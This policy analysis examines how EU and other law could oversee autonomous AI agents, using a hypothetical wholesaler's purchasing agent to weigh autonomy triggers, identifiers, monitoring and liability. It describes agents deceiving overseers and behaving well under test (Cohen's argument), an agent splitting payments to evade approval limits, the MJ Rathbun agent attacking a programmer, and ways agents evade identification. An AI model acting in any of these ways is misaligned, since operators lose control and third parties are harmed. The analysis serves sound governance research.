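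Nugteren argues that when low-risk agents interact, they can create collective risks that no provider has to assess. Suppose 200 wholesalers' agents read the same frost forecast and each orders an extra week's supply of tomatoes. Each order is sensible, but together they empty the market and double the price. A clerk at any one wholesaler would probably have approved the order, so even careful supervision of each agent might not help.

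Something similar happened in the Flash Crash of May 2010. One large sell order set off reactions among automated trading programs that briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual program malfunctioned. Nugteren also cites a 2024 experiment in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. This is weaker evidence for the risk at the wholesaler, because the experiment studied how an attacker could deliberately combine two safe models. But it does show that testing each model separately can miss what they can do together.

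The Commission's draft rule on linked agents would not cover separately controlled agents that trade tomatoes, because together they serve no high-risk purpose. Even for high-risk systems, each provider analyses only the interactions its system encounters, and the Act has no mechanism for providers to share their findings. After an accident, model providers report to the AI Office and high-risk system providers report to national authorities, so no single authority receives all the reports. The office agent's provider does not have to file such a report.

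It can also be hard to work out afterwards which agent was at fault. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, AI identified the agent responsible for a group's failure in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in only 14.2%. Newer models may well do better. But even the human experts who labelled the failures needed more than 30 hours and were uncertain about 15–30% of them, and they had full logs, while a wholesaler would normally have only its own.

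The gap concerns harm that builds up across many companies while each agent appears to be working properly. Each company can switch off its own agent, but has little reason to while its own orders look sensible. Some dealings between agents fall outside this gap. If the office agent agrees to a bad price with one supplier, contract law usually settles which company has to pay. Nugteren also accepts that competition law may deal with collusion better than the AI Act.

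## Proposals to regulate agents by autonomy instead of field of use

No one is required to oversee the office agent, mainly because the AI Act classifies agents by the use their providers intend. Lawmakers could instead classify agents by how independently they work, what they have permission to do, whether their actions can be undone, or how dangerous their underlying models are. These criteria would cover quite different agents, and the Commission alone could not adopt any of them as a general test.

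### What the Commission can add to the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 7 requires the system's intended use to fall within one of the eight existing areas, and the system to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as those already listed. The Omnibus left this article unchanged. Under Article 97, as the European Parliament and Council amended it, the power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects. Either can also block an addition within three months, or within six if it extends the period.

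When the Commission compares risks, it must already consider how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. But these criteria only help the Commission decide whether a use within an existing area is risky enough to list.

Critical infrastructure is one of the Act's high-risk areas, and the only use listed is as a safety component. The Commission could probably add agents that can change the live systems of a major data centre, if it showed a large enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It could not add agents that order tomatoes, however long they work alone, or coding agents at an ordinary software company.

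### What needs new legislation

Adding a new area to Annex III requires an amendment by the European Parliament and the Council. Under Article 112, which the Omnibus also left unchanged, the Commission must review the Annex III list every year, but its first report on the need for new or broader areas is not due until 2 August 2028, with further reports every four years. If necessary, the Commission must then propose amendments. The AI Office must also develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels and deciding which systems to include. The Commission's draft guidelines describe the yearly review and the power to add uses as a way to keep the list "future-proof", but this is true only within the eight existing areas.

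The Commission could propose a new area before the August 2028 deadline. The legislature can also move fairly quickly, since it added the bans on AI-generated intimate material less than two years after the Act entered into force. But the original Act took about three years from proposal to entry into force, so if the Commission waited for the 2028 report, a new area might not take effect until after 2030.

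Adding a new high-risk area would still classify systems by field of use. An area called "commercial purchasing" would cover an office agent that makes purchases, but it would also cover a program that only suggests what to buy, and it would leave out an agent that deletes databases. To regulate agents by autonomy, the legislature would have to change the test in Article 6.

### The criticism of product-based rules

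Gardhouse and colleagues call the Act's method "artifact-centric". It attaches duties to separate technical objects and assumes that one can identify each object's risks and the company responsible for them. But an agent's risk depends on its environment, tools and permissions, which can all change after sale. When the wholesaler connects its agent to a bank account, the risk increases but the duties stay the same.

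The Act covers some later changes, such as a customer giving an agent a high-risk purpose. It does not cover an agent receiving a new password while its purpose stays the same, so the criticism is fair for the office agent.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act instead base their heavier duties on characteristics of the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this avoids some of the difficulty of classifying systems but covers only large developers, so it may miss risky agents from smaller ones. The small firm that built the office agent would have none of these heavier duties.

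They want lawmakers to pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour, and to use contract, tort and financial law, but they do not propose an autonomy threshold themselves. Their approach supports a trigger based on permissions more than one based on autonomy, because an agent with no access to anything can do little harm, however autonomously it works.

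### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It sets out five levels based on the user's role. The right-hand column applies them to ordering stock.

| Level | User's role | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk decides what to order and asks the agent to fill in the form |
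| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and places orders but asks for the clerk's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and even a simple calculator can have a lot if it runs in the background all day. Feng and colleagues treat access to tools separately and call it agency.

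One proposal is to issue "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence of how it interacts with users. A government agency, nonprofit organisation or company would then test the agent privately and issue the certificate. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick after a minor change.

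Feng and colleagues suggest that agents at levels 4 and 5 might need more rigorous testing of their long-term planning, but they do not say which level should trigger legal duties. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives companies a method for sorting the agents they build for themselves into risk tiers. It adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. A law could similarly require supervision from level 4 upwards.

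*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an agent by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. It rates autonomy from A.0 to A.5. At A.3, an agent does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

Their efficacy scale, from E.0 to E.5, rates an agent by the size of its impact and the kind of environment it works in. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. One with intermediate impact scores E.2 in a simulation, E.3 if it affects the real world only through people, and E.4 if it can act on physical objects directly.

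The office agent is hard to place on this scale. Its tomato orders affect the world through the people who load the lorry, but its payments may go through without human involvement, and money in a bank account is not a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scale initial guidance and suggest that considering speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. They do not specify who should apply it or the score above which an agent needs a supervisor.

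### Counting actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a simpler measure, the number of consecutive actions an agent takes by itself. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators can treat sequences of 100 as low-risk too and let an agent take 100 actions in a row before it has to stop. The limit could rise as evidence accumulates, and it would apply regardless of how the company developed the agent.

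Osogami, of IBM Research, is concerned with extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes. Osogami argues that nobody can observe every relevant feature of a complex environment, but an agent can always observe its own actions. The computation used to train a model is a poor basis for regulation, because agents now gain much of their reasoning ability while they run. Computation during use is also hard to regulate, partly because agents can store results from one run and reuse them in another.

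Osogami's proposal is weak for office work because it assumes that developers can exclude harmful actions, so that each remaining action is harmless under normal conditions. Developers cannot exclude payments from an agent that pays invoices, and a single payment on a forged invoice does harm. Regulators would also have to decide whether restarting the agent, or passing its work to another agent, resets the count of actions.

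### Permissions and reversibility

An agent's permissions are easier to inspect than its autonomy. Someone can check whether an agent has a bank password or the right to delete a live database without knowing how it plans. None of the works discussed here contains a legal test based on permissions, but such a test could cover any agent that can spend more than €500 a day, delete live data or change its own access rights. The deployer would have to apply at least part of the test, since it usually grants the permissions.

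A reversibility test would classify an agent by whether someone could undo the worst thing it is able to do. This is closer to the harm, but the result may depend on equipment outside the agent. For example, a company can reverse the deletion of a database only if it has a good backup. Sending an e-mail is also irreversible, so a strict test would cover almost every agent that writes to people.

Faroldi would first separate agents that work in closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to a test environment, from general ones. For closed settings, one suggested measure of risk adds up the probabilities that an agent will break defined rules over the whole course of its behaviour. If the office agent has a 2% chance each month of paying a new supplier without approval and a 0.1% chance of sending out a customer file, the total is 0.021 expected violations a month, or about one every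 four years. European and international standards bodies would develop the measurement methods.

A regulator would learn much more from this than from a list of passwords. But Faroldi concedes that nobody can make such estimates for a truly general agent, the kind for which the field-of-use test works worst. Faroldi favours designing these agents to treat legal rules as reasons for action, but an authority could not enforce this without more research.

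### Dangerous capability

The most restrictive proposal, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), would bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen confirmed that the term means an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

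Cohen and colleagues begin their argument with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward. If people can withhold the reward, a system that plans far better than they do has an incentive to remove them from the process. The researchers think long-term planning agents in general have a similar incentive to deceive people and resist control. Testing is unlikely to reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is released. Cohen added that a method of tricking agents into revealing themselves might work for years and then fail on the first agent that saw through it.

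Regulators would therefore stop companies from building these agents, rather than test finished ones. They would also control the resources needed to build them. Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls to help prevent unlawful development. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be safe, but says nobody knows how to make them. Cohen would relax the rules once researchers knew how.

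The definition describes the kind of system fairly exactly but is much less precise about what level of capability counts as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources to produce the dangerous capabilities. Osogami notes that training computation is the only specific measure they suggest. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that regulators would need such proxies and that there would "absolutely" be false positives.

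Cohen described the chatbots of the time as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily, so current models are probably closer to the definition. But this proposal addresses a different danger from the one at the wholesaler. It would stop a laboratory from creating certain systems but not determine who should supervise an agent built on a permitted model.

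### The triggers applied to three agents

Suppose the office agent makes 3,000 tool calls a day and asks for approval only for its six largest payments. A coding agent can change a company's live systems but asks its user before every command, and the user approves nearly all of them without reading them. A calendar assistant can only rearrange its owner's appointments, which it does overnight without asking. For the comparison, assume that the office agent and the coding agent need some supervision and the calendar assistant does not. The numerical limit on actions is invented.

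| Trigger | Office agent | Coding agent | Calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III | Missed | Missed | Left out |
| Autonomy at level 4 or above | Caught | Missed, because it asks first | Caught wrongly |
| Over 100 actions in a row without a person | Caught | Missed, because it asks first | Left out, unless the diary is very full |
| Permission to spend money or delete live data | Caught | Caught | Left out |
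| Ability to do something nobody can undo | Caught | Caught, unless there are good backups | Left out, until it can send invitations |
| Long-term planning agent above a capability limit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The autonomy level works poorly here because it measures how often an agent asks for approval but not what it can do. The capability limit would permit or ban all three agents together if they run on the same model, even though one of them can only move meetings.

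A permissions trigger gives the best result for these three agents, but it would be a poor replacement for the present field-of-use test. A program that ranks job applicants may have permission only to read CVs and may act only when a recruiter clicks a button. Of the triggers in the table, probably only the first would cover it, along with the capability limit if its model were powerful enough. The Act regulates such a program because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. A permissions trigger would therefore have to be added to the field-of-use test, or applicants would lose the protection they are due to receive in December 2027.

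### Whether anyone can measure autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. The scales also use the same words for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale on which the AI acts as a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3. A law that referred only to "level 3" would therefore be unclear.

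The meaning of "agency" is no more settled. Feng and colleagues connect it with the tools an agent can use, while *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) treats it as a property separate from intelligence and proposes to measure and control it directly.

Regulators and car manufacturers already use a common scale of driving automation, which supporters of autonomy levels can cite as a precedent. But that scale covers only driving, whereas an office agent might work at level 4 when it orders stock and at level 1 when it handles complaints. Regulators would have to rate each task separately or apply the highest rating to the whole product.

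Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a required success rate on all of them. If it fails, a person gradually gives it more help until it succeeds. The result depends heavily on the required success rate and the choice of tasks. If the office agent completes 92% of its orders correctly without help, it is at level 5 when the required rate is 90% but at a lower level when it is 95%. This method could work for comparing products, but a company would have good reason to challenge the result in court if it determined the company's legal duties.

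However, a legal test need not be this precise. Article 7 already requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts, but sets no numbered scale. The objection is also much weaker against a test based on permissions, which a company can usually list.

### Settings and approvals

A user can change an agent's autonomy in seconds. When Anthropic made automated checks the default in Claude Code, many coding agents began to ask for fewer approvals even though their tools had not changed. If the law classified each agent by its current setting, the legal duties attached to it might start and end on the same day.

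Regulators could classify an agent by the highest autonomy its provider allows, as the proposed certificates would. The classification would be stable, but it would cover any product with an automatic mode, even if most customers never used it. Alternatively, the duties could pass to whoever changes the autonomy setting, much as Article 25 makes a customer the provider when it gives an agent a high-risk purpose. That seems reasonable when a company's IT department makes the change, but harsh on a small employer whose clerk clicked "don't ask again".

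An agent's permissions also change, for instance whenever a customer connects a new tool. If the wholesaler added one tool a month and each addition required a new certificate, it would need 12 new certificates a year. A threshold based on a few serious permissions would require much less work, because connecting the agent to a weather forecast would not require a new certificate.

A provider might also add approval requests just to lower an agent's level. The coding agent in the table falls outside the autonomy trigger because it asks for approval, even though its user hardly reads the requests. Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that such inattention is common. Feng and colleagues recognise the problem of "meaningless rubber stamping", and note that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

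It would be better to ignore approvals when deciding whether to regulate an agent, as the Commission largely does for Annex III, and to consider them when deciding whether its operator supervises it properly.

### The burden on harmless tools

A broad autonomy trigger would cover many agents that do little harm, such as the calendar assistant or a program that sorts photographs overnight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against both overburdening low-impact systems and providing too few safeguards for high-impact ones. Such a trigger would especially burden small firms, which might have to document why each simple product was exempt.

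Lawmakers could reduce the burden by covering only agents with serious permissions above a minimum value. With a threshold of €500 a day, a florist's agent that spends €40 on ribbon would be exempt, while the wholesaler's would not. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and some providers would set their agents' spending limits at €499 to avoid the rules. That would be acceptable, because the lower limit would also cap each agent's daily losses.

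A spending limit does not protect people from an agent that only writes to them. The office agent could wrongly refuse refunds to 300 customers without spending any money. Extending the trigger to every agent that can send e-mail would again make it very broad. For that kind of harm, the number of outsiders an agent deals with might be a better threshold than its autonomy or budget.

### Positions in 2026

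In 2026, the EU's institutions kept field of use as the main test for whether an AI system is high-risk. Parliament and the national governments amended dozens of provisions through the Omnibus and narrowed the product route to high-risk status, but left the Commission's power to extend Annex III unchanged. The Commission still relied on intended purpose in its draft guidelines and defended the existing rules as adequate.

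The members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the Act mainly worry about accidents in laboratories' experiments. That worry could support stricter rules for very capable models without supporting an autonomy test for office software. The European businesses that lobbied for a pause in enforcement asked for more time, which doesn't show whether they would prefer rules based on autonomy or on field of use.

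In a brief published in October, Faroldi asks the AI Office to commission an independent study of whether the Act's risk-management duties can work for agents already on the market. The brief also recommends that future standards include a separate risk-assessment method for agents. The standards bodies could develop that method under the present Act, but it would bind the provider of the office agent only if the legislature changed which agents the high-risk rules cover.

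## Proposals for duties on those who build and run agents

After deciding which agents to regulate, lawmakers still have to decide what duties to place on the people who build and run them. Currently, nobody has a general duty to watch the office agent. It has only the controls that the software firm chose to build, and a stranger who receives a message from it may not know who is accountable for it. Most proposals address only one or two of these problems. For example, a company can log everything its agent does and insure it without anyone watching it work.

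### A named operator and an identifier

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and tying it to an agent or its actions. The link would work like a number plate, which lets the police find a car's keeper after an accident. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit.

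An agent identifier, a unique code for one running copy of an agent, can provide the link. The code has to identify the copy because customers can give the same product different tools and instructions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agent could include the code in the header of each request it sends to another company's software. The code could also lead to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, this copy's tools and permissions, and the people and companies involved. If victims reported a fraudulent agent, an authority could look up its card and ask the company running it to investigate or shut it down.

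The wholesaler's regular tomato supplier would learn very little from an identifier alone, since the supplier already knows whose account placed the order. A card showing that the agent may order at most 200 crates without confirmation would be more useful, because the supplier could then query an order for 1,000 before loading the lorry. People who have never dealt with the wholesaler would gain the most from an identifier, as they may have no other way to find out who is behind a message.

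Proposals differ on how to link an agent to those responsible for it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends identifiers that indicate which developer is accountable. For the office agent, such an identifier would not name the wholesaler, which decided what the agent could access. For organisations that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends a central register of agents and ties each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is risky unless a person is responsible for the supervising agent.

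Identifiers do little until other companies recognise them, and attackers can steal them or use them to pick out valuable targets. The information on a card also needs checking. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices but often carried out no checks. One study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those without its certificate.

### Logs and live monitoring

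An activity log records what an agent received and what it did. If the office agent orders ten times too many tomatoes, the wholesaler can use a good log to find out whether the delivery note was wrong, the model misread it or someone changed the instructions, and so what to fix and perhaps whom to sue. Other companies can also keep logs. The supplier's record of the order would be useful if the software firm had lost its own.

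If each of the agent's 3,000 daily tool calls produced 100 kilobytes of records, a year's log would take up about 110 gigabytes and cost a few euros a month to store. Reading the log would cost much more, and a duty to keep logs does not require anyone to read them.

Live monitoring comes much closer to a duty to watch. Software checks each action as it happens and can pause the action until a person confirms it, much as a bank holds a suspicious card payment. Chan and colleagues (2024) think this works best for clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on using certain tools or leaking sensitive data. It can also flag anomalies, and by combining data from many agents it might detect that the agents of 200 wholesalers are buying up the same crop. But it can catch only what the software recognises at the time, so it would probably miss a gradual drift towards one supplier.

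Chan and colleagues assign most monitoring to the "deployer", by which they mean the company that runs an AI system and offers it to users. For the office agent, that is the software firm, or the model provider for its part of the service. Under the AI Act, however, the deployer is the wholesaler. A lawmaker who copied the proposal without noticing this difference would put the duty on a business that may be unable to see inside the agent at all.

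*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which nobody can do with a human employee. But agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Any duty to watch them live would therefore mostly mean running monitoring software, with a person available to respond to its alerts.

### Permission limits, approvals and ways to undo mistakes

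The simplest way to prevent bad actions is to limit what an agent is able to do. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and never more authority than the person who delegates to it. It prefers access controls to written instructions because an agent may ignore or forget instructions. The drug company MSD applies a similar limit to agents that come with other companies' software. By default, these agents can work only inside that software, because they may not have been tested across several systems.

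Human approval then covers the serious actions an agent can still take. IMDA suggests requiring a person's consent for high-stakes or irreversible steps and for unusual behaviour, and refusing the action if no supervisor can be reached. If no supervisor were available over the weekend, the office agent would have to wait until Monday to pay a new supplier.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation, sorted actions this way when it put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. The company first scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

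| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Handle the request without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between programs | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

Dayos says the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that the method is affordable than that it is safe. A wholesaler could copy the method fairly easily by letting the agent reorder familiar goods, having a clerk approve new payees, and preventing the agent from changing suppliers' bank details.

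Approvals also need checking, since people tend to approve actions without reading them. IMDA proposes tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take to decide. If a clerk reviews 1,500 payments a year and 1% of them are wrong, the clerk should reject about 15, so a year with no rejections would suggest that the clerk had stopped reading them.

Some mistakes will still get through, so Chan and colleagues want ways to reverse an agent's actions, which they call rollbacks. Unlike identifiers, rollbacks and approval screens can help a company even if no other company installs them. However, although the wholesaler can restore its own database without outside help, it needs a bank's cooperation to recover a payment.

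### How *Ahead of the Curve* divides the work

Someone has to carry out these measures, but three different companies may control an agent's model, software and daily use. *Ahead of the Curve* (June 2025), by the nonprofit The Future Society, addresses this problem. It groups the measures under risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls on deployment, and the design of human oversight. (Werner's news summary, *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents* (2025), credits the report to a different think tank.)

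Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft, described how the work becomes more specific along the chain. To identify risks, the model provider maps broad ways harm could arise, the firm that builds the agent works out more specific scenarios, and the company that uses it might only have to fill in a form. Model providers bear particular responsibility because they have the most money and expertise.

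This division makes sense for tools that everyone needs, such as a reliable way to interrupt a model. It is less convincing for the office agent's everyday mistakes, because the model provider does not know how many tomatoes the wholesaler normally buys. Filling in a form is also very different from monitoring what an agent does.

The report mainly covers what the existing Act implies. The software firm and the wholesaler could therefore adopt their share of the measures voluntarily for an agent that is not high-risk, but lawmakers would have to amend the Act to require them to do so.

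### Monitoring by regulators

Gardhouse and colleagues want public authorities to maintain "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave in practice, and suggest using the AI Office or another central body to pool the information that companies already submit. They argue that the Act relies too heavily on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market. A report that was accurate when filed can be out of date once customers have connected new tools.

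They do not set out a detailed scheme. One model is the US futures regulator, which, Chan and colleagues note, collects identifiable data about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts. An EU authority could similarly collect identifiable records from agents that spend large sums and only anonymous totals from the rest. It might then notice many purchasing agents reacting to the same frost forecast, a pattern no single wholesaler could see.

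An authority could not supervise individual agents this way. Ten thousand office agents would make 30 million tool calls a day. If officials examined 300 of those calls, they would see one in 100,000. That might reveal a common fault, but it would almost never stop a particular payment.

Even limited monitoring needs skilled staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical posts at $52,000–109,000 in the AI Office, compared with $126,000–175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000–340,000 for technical roles at METR, which tests frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for model providers wanted 200 people working on the Act as a whole. It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power to test frontier systems. If the Office struggles to supervise the largest laboratories, lawmakers should probably not also ask it to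 monitor routine tasks carried out by agents, such as ordering tomatoes.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could instead let companies choose their own methods and hold them liable for the results. Kolt draws on the law on human agents, such as employees and brokers, and treats liability as one of the principles for governing AI agents, alongside visibility and inclusivity. Because fines don't deter software, liability has to deter the people who build and run it.

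Under strict liability, a victim would only have to prove that the agent caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. Suppose the office agent wrongly tells other traders that a small haulier is insolvent, and the haulier loses €5,000 of work. If the new rule covered purely financial loss, the haulier would no longer have to show which checks a reasonable wholesaler would have made. But strict liability would not help the customers wrongly refused an €8 refund, since the wholesaler already owes them the money.

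The European Parliament made a similar proposal in October 2020, when it asked the Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they could show, for instance, that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored its activities and kept it up to date. This second rule would have come close to a general duty to monitor, because an operator that had not monitored its agent would have had trouble defending itself. The Commission never proposed the scheme in that form.

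Compulsory insurance would ensure that people harmed by an agent still received compensation if the firm responsible went bankrupt. It might also improve supervision, if insurers charged less for agents with spending limits and reliable logs. To set fair premiums, insurers would need to know how often different agents fail. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of the actions human overseers reject could help. Until such data exist, a florist might pay far too much for insurance, and a company with generous cover might take less care.

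A milder option is to reward precautions. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that courts or regulators could consider identifiers and similar measures when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents. American law already gives health organisations some credit of this kind for having recognised security practices.

The table sets these proposals against the three things that the office agent may lack.

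| Proposal | A duty to watch | The means to intervene | A person to hold to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named operator and identifier | No | Others can block a particular agent | Yes |
| Activity logs | No, unless someone must read them | No | Partly, as evidence |
| Live monitoring | Yes, mostly through software | Yes, if it can pause an action | Partly, as evidence |
| Permission limits and approvals | Only for actions that need approval | Yes | Yes, for approved actions |
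| Monitoring by regulators | Yes, but across many agents at once | Only through the authority's other powers | No |
| Strict liability with insurance | No, but a reason to watch | No | Yes, with money to pay |

### Instruments that already exist

Singapore has the most complete set of recommendations. It launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, and the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA published a second version in May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it again in June. The framework covers every proposal in the table except monitoring by regulators and strict liability with insurance. It is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations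 remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A Singaporean wholesaler that ignored the framework would not break any rule, but might find it harder to persuade a court that it had been careful.

The United States has so far relied on non-binding technical work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its first two consultations, on the security of agents and on their identity and authorisation. By late October the second consultation had led to a series of posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, such frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what large customers require from suppliers. A software firm might therefore have to adopt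 an agent identity standard to win a contract, even though no law mentions it.

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for laboratories that train or test very capable agents. The practices include monitoring, preserving evidence, shutting agents down and notifying the government, and they "may also apply to deployers". They concern agents that, without instructions, take significant actions that compromise their operators' controls. They might cover an office agent that split a payment to avoid an approval limit, but would not cover one that misread a delivery note.

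California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Labour unions supported Assembly Bill 316, which created the law, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the state's Chamber of Commerce as an opponent. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

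A Californian wholesaler could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake, or that the software firm was partly to blame. The victim would normally still have to prove carelessness under the state's existing rules. The law keeps a person answerable without requiring anyone to watch the agent. It has no exception for hobbyists, so it also applies to someone running an agent at home. Such a law would have a modest effect in the EU, where businesses generally already answer for their own software.

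China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content have been in force since September 2025. Services must put visible labels on certain content and add hidden labels to files, with the service provider's name or code in the hidden label. That name or code resembles an agent identifier, but it identifies the provider of the service rather than the business using it. Labelling content also doesn't help anyone supervise an agent's actions, such as making a payment.

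*Agentic AI*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, reports that several regulators, including Britain's data regulator, have commented on agents. The British regulator's comments are not binding, but British data protection law is, and it gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions that are fully automated.

Britain has gone much further for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a named company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The full scheme was not due to start until 2027, but the Act shows that a legislature can make companies accountable for a machine and require them to monitor it and intervene when its mistakes are dangerous enough to justify those duties.

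### The office agent under the whole package

If the EU made the main proposals compulsory, the order for 1,000 crates would probably not be sent. The monitoring software would compare it with the usual 100 and hold it for the clerk's approval. If the clerk approved it by mistake, the supplier could see from the agent's card that the order exceeded the agent's normal limit, and the log would show who had approved it. A forged invoice for €950 might still be paid if the fraudster imitated a regular supplier, but a rule requiring approval for new bank details would catch many such invoices.

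The cost depends mostly on how much people have to read. In the earlier example, 12 minutes of payment checks a day cost €2,000 a year and prevented €3,000 of losses. If the law also required a clerk to review 100 logged actions every two weeks, at a minute each, this would add about 43 hours a year, or just over €1,700. The total cost would then exceed the losses avoided, unless the reviews prevented further mistakes. Reviewing 30 actions every two weeks instead would cost about €520 a year. A sensible rule would therefore let the wholesaler choose its sample size according to what the agent can do, and exempt an agent that only reads a calendar.

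The software firm would have to build the controls, but it could spread the expense over all its customers. It is also the only one of the two companies that can build a reliable pause into the product. If lawmakers could impose only one new duty on each company, they might require the software firm to supply spending limits, a usable log and a way to stop the agent, and the wholesaler to name someone who responds to alerts.

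### A privately run open-source agent

Nearly all of these proposals work less well for an agent like MJ Rathbun, which attacked a volunteer programmer online and whose operator remains anonymous. The people most likely to misuse an agent are the least likely to give it an identifier, and Rathbun's operator could have declined to register it.

Other companies could make registration harder to avoid. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests that websites and other services could refuse agents without a recognised identifier. GitHub, for example, could have required one before letting the agent open an account. But an agent can use an ordinary browser and pretend to be a person. Cloud companies could question customers who run very large numbers of agents, though they would be unlikely to notice a single agent run by a hobbyist.

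Tracing may be more promising than registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive words or meanings, called canaries, in material an agent will read. The agent's vendor can then search for them and find the owner. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly on agents whose owners were not trying to hide. For hostile owners, the researchers designed canaries that survive paraphrasing and cannot be removed without damaging the agent's work.

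Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom the agent attacked, could have put a canary in his reply to it. Any of the model providers the operator used could then have searched its records for the canary, although each saw only part of the agent's activity. The method would not help if an agent ran entirely on its owner's computer, because no provider would have records to search.

Strict liability would give Shambaugh a stronger claim once he found the operator, and a compensation fund could pay him if he never did. EU countries already have such funds for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar fund would be hard to justify for insulting blog posts, but easier if anonymous agents began causing serious financial harm.

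IMDA has published advice on OpenClaw, the free software that ran the agent MJ Rathbun. It recommends using separate agents for narrow tasks, keeping them off devices that hold sensitive data, and not leaving them unsupervised for long periods. This advice would help a careful hobbyist, but MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have ignored it.

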